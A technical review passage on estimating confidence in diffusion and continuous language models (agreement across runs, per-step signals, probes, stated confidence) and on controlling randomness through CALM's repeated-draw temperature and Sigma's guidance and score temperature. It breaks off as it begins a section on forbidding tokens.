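Researchers usually group different wordings of the same answer by having a second language model check whether two answers imply each other. Twenty answers make 190 pairs to check. Semantic entropy applies the entropy formula to these groups instead of to tokens. If three groups contain 70%, 20% and 10% of the answers, the semantic entropy is 0.80 nats, compared with 1.10 for an even three-way split and zero for complete agreement. The original version weights answers by their sequence probabilities, but counting the answers in each group is enough when a model has no such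 probabilities.

Agreement depends on how much randomness the sampler allows. *CaliDist* (2026) uses 15 runs at a temperature of 1.5, so an answer that appears 12 times gets a confidence of 0.8, but it might get a different score at another temperature. In an experiment in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), average agreement fell from 66% at a temperature of 0.2 to 30% at 2.0, while accuracy stayed near 37% up to a temperature of about 1.6. Continuous models have more settings that affect agreement, including the guidance strength, the number of steps and the amount of fresh noise. A deterministic sampler that always started from the same noise would give the same answer every time, so its perfect agreement would not measure confidence.

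Agreement between runs also doesn't show that an answer is true. A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is Australia's capital may give that answer in all 20 runs. In Huang and colleagues' tests of autoregressive models, the models repeated most of their confident errors when they answered again.

Even so, agreement did well in a direct test on a diffusion model. Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Unsure but Certain*, gave LLaDA-8B, a masked discrete diffusion model, 400 school mathematics problems with some of the letters swapped. It solved 37% of them. The table compares several ways of scoring its confidence:

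| Confidence score | Answers generated | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 1 | 0.575 | 0.610 |
| Token probabilities with a fitted temperature | 1 | 0.575 | 0.133 |
| Agreement with one extra answer | 2 | 0.711 | 0.394 |
| Agreement with two extra answers | 3 | 0.771 | 0.286 |
| Agreement with ten extra answers | 11 | 0.842 | 0.117 |
| Semantic entropy with ten extra answers | 11 | 0.791 | 0.373 |

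Generating one extra answer improved the ranking more than any single-run method tested. Semantic entropy probably did worse than agreement because it measures how much the answers vary, rather than whether they match the one the user receives.

The token probabilities were almost useless here. They averaged 0.988 on the clean problems and 0.982 on the garbled ones, although accuracy fell from 56% to 37%. Yadav and colleagues think the model reads a garbled question as a different coherent problem and solves that one consistently. The misreadings probably vary from run to run, because agreement between repeated answers worked well as a measure of confidence. If the model always misread a question the same way, its answers would agree on the wrong result.

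The main drawback is the added computation, since every extra answer takes a full run. For Sigma, 20 answers of up to 32 tokens would take at least 5,120 passes through the network with the original 256-step sampler, but about 160 with the distilled version. Few-step generation could make checking agreement much more practical for continuous models.

### Signals from a single run

Many diffusion models compute a vocabulary distribution at every step, and the way it changes may show how difficult a choice was. Suppose that only "tea" and "coffee" can fill a position, and that the model takes five steps:

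| Step | Top token | Its probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tea | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 2 | coffee | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 3 | tea | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 4 | tea | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 5 | tea | 0.98 | 0.10 |

The first-step confidence is 0.55, the average entropy is 0.48 nats, and the top token changes twice. It settles at step 3, if settling means that it then stays the same for three steps. None of these results can be determined from the last row alone.

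First-step confidence predicts settling time well in at least one discrete model. In *CAI-DLLM*, Amin, Afroz and Nikolopoulos (2026) recorded LLaDA-8B's predictions on 1,319 mathematics problems. Tokens with first-step confidence above 0.50 settled after about 5 steps, while those below 0.25 took about 30 to 50. Amin and colleagues rely on this difference to use fewer steps on easy tokens. They didn't test whether tokens that settle early are more often right, and a model can settle quickly on a wrong answer.

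*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such signals can be used to detect bad answers from four discrete models. LLaDA-1.5, Dream and ReFusion use masks and have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Google's DiffusionGemma uses random tokens and has 26 billion parameters, of which 4 billion are active at a time. The eight datasets cover question answering, mathematics, summarisation and translation. The baselines include token probabilities, attention patterns, repeated sampling and detectors trained on labelled answers.

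Their main measure, the prediction rejection ratio, shows how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as a system discards its least confident ones, up to half of the total. Discarding at random scores 0 and discarding in the best possible order scores 1. The table gives averages over the datasets:

| Signal | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream | ReFusion | DiffusionGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
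| Probability of the text at the last step | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Changes of the top token | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Number of steps used | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Average entropy over the steps | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Confidence when each token becomes final | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| D-CoCoA-L, a combined score | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| KLE, based on repeated answers | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

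The last-step probability is the closest counterpart to a continuous model's final softmax, and it was the weakest signal for all four models. The confidence when a token becomes final was a much better signal and required no extra passes. D-CoCoA-L combines this confidence with a comparison between the draft at each step and the finished text, using a small separate model to measure how much the meaning has changed. KLE is related to semantic entropy but allows for degrees of similarity between answers.

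For LLaDA-1.5 and Dream, the combined score came close to KLE with far less computation. On the mathematics problems with LLaDA-1.5, it added about 4 trillion arithmetic operations per answer, while KLE added about 1,870 trillion. The two approaches also work together. Two extra answers raised LLaDA-1.5's combined score from 0.35 to 0.38, which matched the best unsupervised method in the study, and further answers hardly helped. GPT-2's perplexity scored only 0.05 at detecting bad answers.

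Vazhentsev and colleagues also proved that, for a perfectly calibrated masked model, the average shift in meaning between drafts and final text can't exceed the training loss. This gives the measure some theoretical support, but probably not much. The shift lies between 0 and 1, while the loss is summed over all tokens and will often exceed 1 unless the text is very short. When the loss exceeds 1, any possible shift satisfies the limit.

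These scores can rank answers, but they are not probabilities that an answer is correct. Vazhentsev and colleagues report calibration errors, averaging 0.14 for confidence measured when tokens become final, but they first rescaled each signal so that its lowest value in each dataset became 0 and its highest became 1. An answer's rescaled score therefore depends on which other answers are in the dataset.

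Two other methods, both for discrete diffusion, use the same kind of record differently. *TRE* (2026) measures the entropy of tokens as the model reveals them, on the grounds that a sampler that reveals easy tokens first leaves the difficult ones for later. *DeMTS* (2026) trains a detector on the entropy of every token at every step and on information about the context.

### Which of these signals continuous models could offer

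LangFlow, Plaid and Sigma compute a vocabulary distribution at every step, so anyone who runs them can record the same entropies and changes. Nobody seems to have tested whether these records distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

First-step confidence has the best theoretical case for carrying over from discrete to continuous models. A fully masked passage and one of pure noise both contain no information about the answer, so ideal models of either kind should give the same first-step probabilities after the same prompt. Both kinds also share a weakness, which is that these probabilities at later positions average over every possible wording of the earlier text.

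In the masked models, the most successful signal that needs no extra computation is the confidence when a token becomes final. Continuous models have no exact counterpart, because all the tokens in a text or block become final together, when almost every probability is close to 1. The confidence at the step where the top token stops changing might replace it. DiffusionGemma is a closer comparison than the masked models, because its positions always hold tokens that can keep changing. In DiffusionGemma, the average entropy over the steps did better than the combined scores and KLE, which is a reason to try it first on continuous models.

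Changes of the top token would mean something slightly different, since a change can show that the noise led to a less likely word. In the earlier one-word example, where A has a probability of 0.7 and B has 0.3, A is on top at the start of every run, so the top token must change at least once in each run that ends in B. With an ideal model, at least 40% of all runs stay with A throughout. But a run without changes looks the same whether the model gave A a probability of 0.7 or 0.99.

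ELF computes logits only at the end, but a developer can run its decode pass on intermediate vectors, which requires an extra pass for each step examined. In Du and Ma's experiments, signals from ELF's runs were poor predictors of perplexity, but they might still detect factual errors. A model that generates text in a single step has no intermediate steps to examine. In Vazhentsev and colleagues' tests on multiple-choice questions, LLaDA-1.5 produced its one-token answers in one step, and the number of changes was no better than chance as a confidence signal.

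For models that predict only vectors, the spread of the plausible vectors is not a reliable replacement for entropy, because a large spread may mean only that two candidates lie far apart. *Designing Transformers for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows why the two measures can differ. An even choice between two tokens always has an entropy of ln 2, but the variance is twice as large if their embeddings point in opposite directions as it is if they are at right angles. Vector length is not a reliable measure of confidence either. In Wu and colleagues' model, longer noisy vectors give more concentrated token probabilities, but the researchers describe this as a property of the noising process, "not a calibration objective".

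*Flowing with Confidence* (de Kruiff, Coscia and colleagues, 2026) presents a method from outside language modelling that works directly on vectors. It trains a flow-matching model with small random disturbances to its weights, whose size depends on the current state. During generation, the method calculates how much these disturbances would change the direction of movement and combines the results over the run. This gives a score in one run with about the usual amount of computation, whereas k separate models would need k runs. In tests on a two-dimensional pattern, handwritten digits and crystal structures, low confidence went with malformed digits and implausible crystals.

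This method would suit ELF because it needs no vocabulary, but it has to be part of training, and de Kruiff and colleagues report no tests on text. Their score is highest where the flow divides between several possible outcomes. An image or crystal sample that gets stuck there may well be defective. But in text, the flow also divides when two wordings are equally good, so the score might be as high for a choice between "big" and "large" as for a doubtful fact.

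### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a network's internal activations. It can use any layer, so it doesn't need a distribution over tokens, but it needs access to the network and labelled examples.

Chiu and Liu (2026), in *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, trained linear probes to predict whether LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B would produce a correct output. The tasks were JSON-formatted data, school mathematics, short Python programs and science questions. The probes used activations saved at seven points in a 128-step run. Their AUROC was already between 0.61 and 0.80 at the first step. It then rose by about 0.08 to 0.11 on mathematics, programming and science, but only by about 0.04 on JSON.

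Much of the early signal seems to reflect how hard the question is. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model, did about as well on most tasks after reading only the prompt. Chiu and Liu also generated five versions of each JSON output from different random seeds and used the probe after one step to choose the most promising one. This didn't improve accuracy. At that point, the probe could identify hard questions but not which runs would turn out well.

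They then simulated a system that stops a run as soon as the probe is at least 80% sure it will fail. This avoided 36% to 98% of wasted steps, depending on the model and task. These percentages refer to the steps that would have gone into the rejected outputs, not to all computation, and they leave out the cost of the probe. They also don't show how often the system would reject a good output. The probe's overall accuracy gives a better idea of that:

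| Model and task | Wasted steps avoided | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the commoner outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, JSON | 98.4% | 73.5% | 51.5% |
| LLaDA, mathematics | 61.3% | 73.5% | 66.3% |
| LLaDA, programs | 95.5% | 66.5% | 59.1% |
| LLaDA, science | 82.9% | 79.6% | 78.2% |
| Dream, JSON | 96.7% | 72.4% | 54.0% |
| Dream, mathematics | 36.0% | 73.5% | 61.5% |
| Dream, programs | 97.8% | 70.0% | 55.6% |
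| Dream, science | 61.4% | 75.9% | 74.5% |

The probe was useful on JSON, though still wrong about a quarter of the time, and it was only slightly better than guessing on the science questions. It consistently outperformed the models' own token probabilities and entropies in the same simulation by 5 to 20 percentage points, so the activations contain information about correctness that those simple scores don't capture.

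Yadav and colleagues obtained a similar result with the garbled mathematics problems. A probe on the activations of the finished answer, fitted on 200 labelled questions, reached an AUROC of 0.665, compared with 0.575 for token probabilities. The method helped on only 5 of 11 benchmarks and made the ranking clearly worse on one.

They also tested a probe that detected whether the question contained errors. Used as a confidence score, it had a calibration error of only 0.012. Its AUROC was just 0.533, because it gave right and wrong answers nearly the same score. A developer choosing by calibration alone would have picked the least useful score in the comparison.

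Continuous models also have internal activations, so the method should apply to them, even to ELF and CALM. Whether the activations reveal failures equally well is unknown. Chiu and Liu describe the extension to continuous diffusion as an open question.

### Training for better token probabilities

Another approach is to improve the per-step probabilities during training. A loss based on average embeddings can't distinguish predictions that average to the same vector, such as the two even splits in the earlier compass example.

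Jiang and colleagues avoid this with Token Identity Brier Flow (TIBF), which compares the probabilities directly with the correct token:

loss = ½ Σ_v (p_v − δ_v)²

Here δ_v is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. If the correct token is "north", the split between "north" and "south" has a loss of 0.25, while the split between "east" and "west" has a loss of 0.75. If the true probabilities given the noisy vectors are q_v, the expected loss is

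½ Σ_v (p_v − q_v)² + ½ (1 − Σ_v q_v²)

The prediction affects only the first part, which is zero when p equals q. The loss therefore rewards correct probabilities, as cross-entropy does. The second part is the remaining uncertainty from noise in the vectors, and it depends on the embeddings. Jiang and colleagues keep the embeddings fixed so that further training can reduce the loss only by improving the probabilities.

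They continued training LangFlow for 100,000 updates with each of three losses, and repeated every experiment three times. The table shows the results with fixed embeddings. The perplexity on real text is an upper bound from the flow calculation that includes the changes through self-conditioning, and lower values are better throughout:

| Loss | Generative perplexity, OpenWebText | Real-text perplexity, OpenWebText | Generative perplexity, LM1B | Real-text perplexity, LM1B |
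|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average embedding | 43.7 | 40.4 | 83.6 | 54.4 |
| Cross-entropy | 53.6 | 38.4 | 89.9 | 46.4 |
| TIBF | 34.9 | 41.6 | 80.1 | 55.5 |

TIBF generated text that was more predictable under GPT-2, but TIBF assigned lower probability to real text than cross-entropy did, at least by these bounds. Its advantage in generation is clear, but there is little evidence that its probabilities are better. Even perfect per-step probabilities would be conditional on a particular set of noisy vectors, so users would still need a way to turn them into confidence in a finished answer.

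*Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) presents a method for masked models that requires no further training of the main network. The method treats part of the weights as uncertain and uses the resulting predictions to decide which tokens to fill in and when. At some settings, this improved the calibration of sequence confidence without harming task performance. The general idea could apply to a continuous denoiser, but the decoding rule relies on positions becoming final one after another.

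### Confidence stated in words

A user can also ask the model to state its confidence, which takes one short extra generation and no access to the model's internals. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that after training on human feedback, some models' stated confidence is more reliable than their token probabilities.

Stated confidence still tends to be too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. In the forecasting experiment from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, average stated confidence stayed near 50% at all temperatures, while accuracy was about 37%.

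A model's stated confidence also depends on how the user asks for it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models state higher confidence in an answer when it appears as their own, and that presenting the same answer as if it came from the user improved calibration. Anyone can try this with any model that follows instructions.

A continuous model needs instruction tuning before it can respond usefully when asked to state its confidence. Sigma has had this tuning, but small research models such as LangFlow have been trained only to produce general text. The model would also generate the percentage through the same noisy process as the rest of the text, so it might write "80%" in one run and "60%" in the next. Averaging several replies would reduce this variation but not a general tendency towards overconfidence.

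### No calibration test of a continuous model

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published test that directly compares a continuous language model's confidence with how often its answers are right. Jiang and colleagues study a related subject, but they mainly report perplexity and whether different readouts choose the same token. The readouts agreed at 99.99% to 100% of positions, which shows that the finished vectors were unambiguous, but not whether the text was correct.

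Sigma would suit this test because it can answer questions and its developers started from a known autoregressive model. Researchers could ask both models the same questions, draw 20 answers to each question from each model, and compare how often the answers agree with how often they are correct. Recording Sigma's per-step probabilities in the same runs would also show whether a signal that takes less compute can replace the repeated answers. Researchers would need to repeat the test with different guidance strengths and numbers of steps, since a score that is well calibrated at one setting may be overconfident at another.

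## How can randomness be turned up or down without sampling from logits?

In an ordinary language model, the program draws each token after the model has computed the logits, so dividing the logits by a temperature changes the draw. In a continuous model, the noise usually determines the wording before the final logits exist. Developers can still control randomness by drawing many samples and selecting among them, as CALM does, or by changing how the vectors move during denoising, as Sigma and ELF do. CALM's method can reproduce temperature exactly but may need thousands of draws. Changing how the vectors move takes little extra computation but produces a different distribution than temperature would.

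### Temperature at the readout

Sigma, ELF and CALM all take the highest-scoring token at the readout. Temperature can't affect that choice because it doesn't change the ranking of the tokens.

If the readout sampled tokens at random instead, temperature would usually have only a tiny effect. In the earlier one-word example, the model gives token A a probability of 70% and token B 30%. In the run that ended in B, B's logit was already about 15 higher than A's when a reached 0.95. A temperature of 2 halves that gap, which gives A a probability of about 1 in 2,000. ELF's tokens likewise barely changed with its readout temperature.

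CALM's decoder is deliberately insensitive to noise in the vector. Shao and colleagues report that it recovers more than 99.9% of tokens even when Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.3 shifts every number in the vector. Nearly all of the variety in CALM's output therefore comes from the network that generates the vectors.

An extremely high readout temperature would change more words, but mostly where a vector is malformed or ambiguous. CoDAR is a partial exception because its decoder determines some of the wording.

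### Exact temperature from repeated draws

Dividing logits by a temperature T is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results:

P_T(x) = P(x)^(1/T) / Z, with Z = Σ_x P(x)^(1/T)

CALM can't compute P(x), but it can draw samples from the distribution, each a group of four tokens. Sampling at T = 0.5 weights each x by P(x)², which is the probability that two independent draws both give x. So Shao and colleagues draw twice, keep the result if the draws agree, and otherwise discard both and start again. For T = 1/n, all n draws must agree.

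Suppose only three groups are possible, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

| | No temperature | T = 0.5 | T = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Group B | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Group C | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1 | 0.38 | 0.072 |
| Expected draws | 1 | 5.3 | 55 |

At T = 0.5, the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38. An attempt takes two draws and succeeds 38% of the time, so the expected number of draws is 2/0.38, or 5.3. At T = 0.25, four draws must agree, and the expected number rises to 55.

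The method also needs many draws when the model has many plausible continuations. If 1,000 groups are equally likely, two draws agree on average once in 1,000 attempts, so a single output takes an average of 2,000 draws. The extra draws don't change the output distribution in this case, because temperature has no effect on a uniform distribution.

Other temperatures need a fractional power. At T = 2/3, for instance, the power is 1.5, or 1 + 0.5. The program takes one draw as a candidate and then has to accept it with probability P(x)^0.5, although it doesn't know P(x). Shao and colleagues solve this with a Bernoulli factory, a procedure that uses a coin of unknown bias to simulate another coin whose bias is a chosen function of the first. The program keeps drawing until one of two things happens:

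- If a new draw matches the candidate, the program accepts the candidate.
- If the i-th new draw does not match, the program starts again from the beginning with probability α/i, where α is the fractional part of the power. Otherwise it draws again.

With α = 0.5, the chance of starting again is 0.5 after the first mismatch, 0.25 after the second and 0.17 after the third. The total probability of accepting x is exactly P(x)^α, which is 71% for group A and 45% for group C. The final probabilities of the three groups are 0.58, 0.27 and 0.15, and an output takes 4.4 draws on average.

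The expected number of draws can be highest at temperatures just below 1, even though the distribution barely changes there. A rare group of four tokens is unlikely to come up as a candidate, but if it does, the program may need an enormous number of draws to match it. These effects nearly cancel, so every possible group adds almost one draw to the expected total, however rare it is. In the worst case, the total approaches the number of possible groups. Shao and colleagues advise against using such temperatures. The method doesn't work above 1, so it can only make CALM's output less random.

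### The batch approximation

For low temperatures, Shao and colleagues also propose drawing one large batch and counting the matches within it. Suppose T = 0.5 and ten draws give A, C, A, D, B, E, A, F, B and G. The three copies of A form three matching pairs and the two copies of B form one, so the program outputs A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. At T = 1/3 it would count triples instead. If the batch contains no triples, the program counts pairs, and if there are no pairs either, it picks one of the draws at random.

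This always produces an output, but the probabilities are biased for any finite batch. For example, with a batch of two at T = 0.5, the program outputs the shared result if the draws agree and picks one at random if they don't. This is equivalent to a single ordinary draw, so group A keeps its original probability of 0.50. A batch of three raises it to 0.56, still well below the correct 0.66. Shao and colleagues prove that the bias disappears as the batch grows.

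Their experiments measured how often a sample matched the real continuation and how often two samples were identical, averaged over sequences of one to four tokens. With T fixed at 1/3, increasing the batch size from 1 to 1,000 raised both measures over a wide range. Varying T from 1/2 to 1/6 with a batch size of 500 changed them much less.

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* compared CALM with an ordinary transformer that had nearly the same BrierLM score. As the batch grew, CALM gained accuracy and lost variety along almost the same curve as the transformer did when its temperature fell from 1 to 0.4. A batch of about 100 samples matched a transformer temperature of 0.6, and about 200 matched 0.5. CALM's nominal temperature was 1/3 throughout, so a user would have to tune the batch size as well as the temperature.

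CALM can draw the samples in parallel, and each needs only a pass through its small output network. But drawing 200 samples to produce four tokens still takes roughly as much computation as 20 passes through the full model. Shao and colleagues suggest looking for methods that need less computation, such as scaling the random input to the output network.

The two models can choose different words even when their curves are similar, because CALM applies temperature to groups of tokens and the transformer applies it to single tokens. Suppose the next word is "tea" with probability 0.6 or "coffee" with probability 0.4. Ten equally likely words can follow "tea", but only one can follow "coffee". At T = 0.5, applying temperature to single tokens raises the probability of "tea" to 0.69. Applying it to pairs lowers that probability to 0.18, because each of the ten "tea" pairs starts at 0.06, while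 the single "coffee" pair starts at 0.4.

In principle, the method works with any model that can produce samples, including Sigma. But each sample from Sigma would take a full denoising run, and two independently sampled blocks of 32 tokens would seldom match exactly unless the text was highly predictable.

### Guidance and score temperature

Sigma's developers, Yang and colleagues, instead change the denoiser's prediction at every step. Their first control is classifier-free guidance:

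e_guided = e_0 + w (e_c − e_0)

Here e_c is the predicted embedding when the network is given the prompt and the earlier text, e_0 is the prediction without them, and w is the guidance strength. The difference between the two predictions is the context's contribution, and a w above 1 amplifies it. In the one-word example, if the prediction at the start is 0.4 with context and 0 without, a strength of 2 gives 0.8 and a strength of 3 gives 1.2, which is beyond A's embedding of +1. The state then moves further towards whatever the context makes more likely.

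Guidance needs two predictions, but Yang and colleagues compute both in a single pass, which took only about 4% longer when requests were processed one at a time. Sigma needs no special training for guidance because its training sequences often begin in the middle of a document, which teaches the network to denoise a block without context.

Hu and colleagues apply the same formula to ELF's direction of movement. For text without a prompt, they use self-conditioning as the context, so guidance amplifies the previous draft's effect. They train the network to output the guided prediction directly, which avoids a second pass.

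Sigma's other control is score temperature, written τ:

e_sharp = z/a + (1/τ) (e_c − z/a)

Dividing the noisy vector *z* by *a* gives a crude estimate of the clean embedding, without accounting for the noise. The denoiser's prediction corrects this estimate, and lowering the score temperature τ enlarges the correction. A τ of 1 leaves the correction unchanged, and a τ of 0.1 makes it ten times as large.

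Substituting the formula into Sigma's samplers makes z/a move 1/τ times as far towards the original prediction at each step as it would without score temperature. The stochastic sampler still adds the usual amount of fresh noise, so the prediction has more influence relative to the noise when τ is below 1. Score temperature needs no extra pass through the network, and developers can apply it before or after guidance.

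A small τ lengthens every step, so it can make the state overshoot when the steps are already large. This probably explains why the best τ for the 3-billion-parameter Sigma rose as the number of deterministic steps fell, from 0.1 with 256 steps to 0.3 with 32, 0.6 with 8 and 0.8 with 4.

### How much the controls help Sigma

Yang and colleagues ran most of their comparisons on an unregularised version of the 3-billion-parameter model, trained without an extra loss that keeps the token embeddings spread out. The table shows its accuracy on the 164 Python problems of HumanEval and on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, with 256 stochastic steps:

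| Controls | HumanEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 52.4% |
| Guidance alone, at the best strength | 47.0% (w = 9) | 82.4% (w = 10) |
| Guidance and score temperature (w = 2, τ = 0.1) | 59.5% | 84.5% |

These gains are less surprising given that Sigma, without the controls, samples from its full learned distribution, much as an ordinary model does at a temperature of 1, and one bad token can break a program. The autoregressive models in the same study always took the most probable token, so their scores are not comparable with the 13.2% Sigma gets without the controls. The 59.5% it gets with them is closer to a fair comparison.

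Too much guidance can lower accuracy. With 64 deterministic steps and τ = 0.3, HumanEval accuracy rose from 42.9% without guidance to 56.2% at a strength of 4, then fell to 31.2% at 16. Accuracy also depends on what the second prediction leaves out. When Yang and colleagues removed only self-conditioning from the second prediction, HumanEval accuracy with 256 stochastic steps reached at most 32.5%, compared with 47.0% when they removed both self-conditioning and the context.

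Sigma's developers trained its distilled version on text that the original model had generated with guidance and score temperature, so the sharpening is built into the distilled version's weights. It uses neither control, which saves computation but means users can no longer adjust them.

### The same controls applied to logits

Sigma computes logits at every step, so its developers could also test guidance and temperature in their more familiar form. Logit guidance combines the logits with and without context before the softmax:

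e = Σ_i softmax(l_0 + w (l_c − l_0))_i e_i

Logit temperature divides the logits by T instead, and setting T = 0 replaces the average embedding with that of the most probable token. Both change only the path of the vectors, since at the end the program still takes the top token from the unmodified logits.

Yang and colleagues used the unregularised 3-billion-parameter model and generated ten answers per problem. The table compares the best result for each kind of guidance:

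| Test | Sampler | Logit guidance | Embedding guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 64 deterministic steps, τ = 0.3 | 83.5% (w = 2) | 83.2% (w = 5) |
| GSM8K | 256 stochastic steps, τ = 1 | 76.8% (w = 2) | 82.4% (w = 10) |
| HumanEval | 64 deterministic steps, τ = 0.3 | 53.8% (w = 2) | 56.2% (w = 4) |
| HumanEval | 256 stochastic steps, τ = 1 | 29.7% (w = 2) | 47.0% (w = 9) |

Logit guidance matched embedding guidance in the first test and did worse in the others, by up to 17 points. It always did best at a strength of 2 and got steadily worse as the strength increased. Yang and colleagues tested it only up to 5, but this decline makes a better result at higher strengths unlikely.

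The decline may come from how logit guidance treats rare tokens. It gives each token a weight of p_c^w / p_0^(w−1), where p_c is the token's probability with context and p_0 its probability without. Suppose a sensible token has probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1, and an unsuitable one has 0.001 and 0.000001. At a strength of 3, their weights are about 34 and 1,000, so the unsuitable token gets the larger weight. Embedding guidance subtracts probabilities instead of dividing them, so the unsuitable token's weight would be only about 0.003.

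Logit temperature did better, at least without guidance. These are the GSM8K results with 256 stochastic steps and τ = 1. Each column pairs a temperature with logit guidance of strength 1/T, which would be the same operation if the model had no preference between tokens without context:

| T | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit temperature | 52.4% | 76.9% | 79.1% | 79.0% | 79.1% | 78.7% | 78.6% |
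| Logit guidance at w = 1/T | 52.4% | 76.8% | 75.2% | 69.5% | 60.8% | not tested | not tested |

Logit temperature achieved most of the gain from embedding guidance without a second prediction. In logit guidance, using the prediction without context gave no benefit at a strength of 2 and worsened the results at higher strengths.

Yang and colleagues also combined logit temperature with the embedding controls, using 64 deterministic steps and τ = 0.3 on GSM8K:

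| T | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 68.2% | 77.6% | 77.4% | 76.1% | 71.8% |
| Embedding guidance (w = 5) | 83.2% | 81.4% | 81.5% | 80.0% | 76.8% |

Adding logit temperature to score temperature alone raised accuracy by 9.4 points, but adding it when guidance was also used lowered accuracy. Yang and colleagues therefore kept the embedding controls as their default. They compared the methods on only one model and two benchmarks, and they measured accuracy rather than how closely either method matches ordinary temperature.

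### Why sharpening every step is not the same as temperature

In the one-word example, the probability of A is the sigmoid of two terms added together, the evidence from the noisy vector and the model's preference. Ordinary temperature at T = 0.5 squares the odds of 7 to 3. To match it, a sampler would have to double the preference and leave the evidence alone. Logit temperature doubles both. With a = 0.6 and z = −0.6, as in the earlier run, the evidence is −1.125 and the preference is 0.847:

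| Method | Calculation | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | −1.125 + 0.847 | 0.43 |
| Correct for T = 0.5 | −1.125 + 2 × 0.847 | 0.64 |
| Logit temperature of 0.5 | 2 × (−1.125 + 0.847) | 0.36 |

The correct change favours A, the more probable token, while logit temperature favours B because it also amplifies the effect of the noise. An ordinary model would always output A at a temperature of zero, but an ideal deterministic sampler with a logit temperature of zero at every step would still output B in about 10% of runs. These runs start below −1.30, where the noise is strong enough to outweigh A's higher probability partway through.

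Guidance and score temperature have a related problem. Yang and colleagues describe their combined effect as sharpening the distribution of noisy vectors:

(p(z | context)^w · p(z)^(1−w))^(1/τ)

Ordinary temperature sharpens the distribution of clean tokens. To reproduce this by denoising, a sampler would need to sharpen that distribution first and then add noise. Sharpening the noisy distribution directly gives a different result.

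In *Temporal Score Rescaling for Temperature Sampling in Diffusion and Flow Models*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) show the distortion in simple cases. They used a distribution with six equal peaks, divided into two classes of three, and tried to sharpen one class. Strong guidance favoured the outer peaks. Another common method, reducing the sampler's random noise by a constant factor, favoured the central peak. They argue that constant noise reduction restricts exploration too much early on, when the sampler is still choosing between peaks, and too little later.

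Their own method multiplies the score, the direction that leads to more probable vectors, by a factor that changes during the run:

r = (η σ² + 1) / (η σ²/k + 1)

Here η is the signal-to-noise ratio a²/s², σ is the assumed width of each peak, and k sets the amount of sharpening. The method narrows each peak but keeps the proportion of samples in each one. That suits images, where a peak contains many slight variations. A token's embedding is a single point with a width of zero, so the formula gives r = 1 and changes nothing. Even if the method worked perfectly on token embeddings, it would not make a likely word more likely, because the proportion of samples in each peak would stay the same.

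Yang and colleagues note that score temperature is a special case of this method. It assumes a very large σ, which makes r equal k, or 1/τ, at every step. That assumption is far from true of token embeddings, so the formula gives no reason to expect score temperature to preserve the proportions between words. *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (2026) offers another alternative to constant rescaling. It also queries the denoiser at a noise level different from the current state's.

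### What happens to diversity

Like temperature, the controls involve a trade-off between quality and variety, although they don't reproduce temperature itself. In ELF, stronger guidance lowered generative perplexity but also reduced unigram entropy, so the text became more predictable and less varied.

For Sigma, the best value of τ depends on how many attempts are allowed. Yang and colleagues generated 256 programs for each problem in MBPP, another set of Python tasks, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of the first k programs worked. The best τ was 0.1 for a single attempt. As k grew, it rose to 0.4, then 0.7 and finally 1.0, the model's own level of randomness. Strong sharpening makes a single answer more reliable, but variety is more useful when only one of many answers has to be right.

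The choice of sampler also affects how varied the answers are. Yang and colleagues measured the variety among eight answers to each of a set of mathematics, programming and creative writing prompts. The original model's answers were less varied with 32 deterministic steps than with its 256-step stochastic sampler. The distilled 3-billion-parameter model needed as few as four steps to match the variety of the stochastic sampler.

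There is much less evidence on making text more random than the model's own distribution. Yang and colleagues tested score temperatures only up to 1. Xu and colleagues found that slightly flatter distributions improved generated images, but none of their five applications involved text. A score temperature above 1 would weaken the pull towards the denoiser's prediction, which might leave more vectors in the empty space between tokens instead of widening the choice of sensible words.

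## How can words be required, forbidden, constrained or marked?

Guidance and score temperature change how random a whole text is, but they can't target a particular word. In an ordinary model, banning a token removes it before sampling, and the rest of the sentence follows from the token sampled instead. In a continuous model, a ban at the readout, where embeddings are converted to tokens, guarantees that the token is absent but comes too late for the surrounding text to adapt. Intervening earlier lets the text adapt but doesn't by itself guarantee that the token is absent.

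### Forbidding "Paris"

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and a developer has forbidden the token "Paris". Without the ban, the model would write "The capital is Paris, on the Seine".

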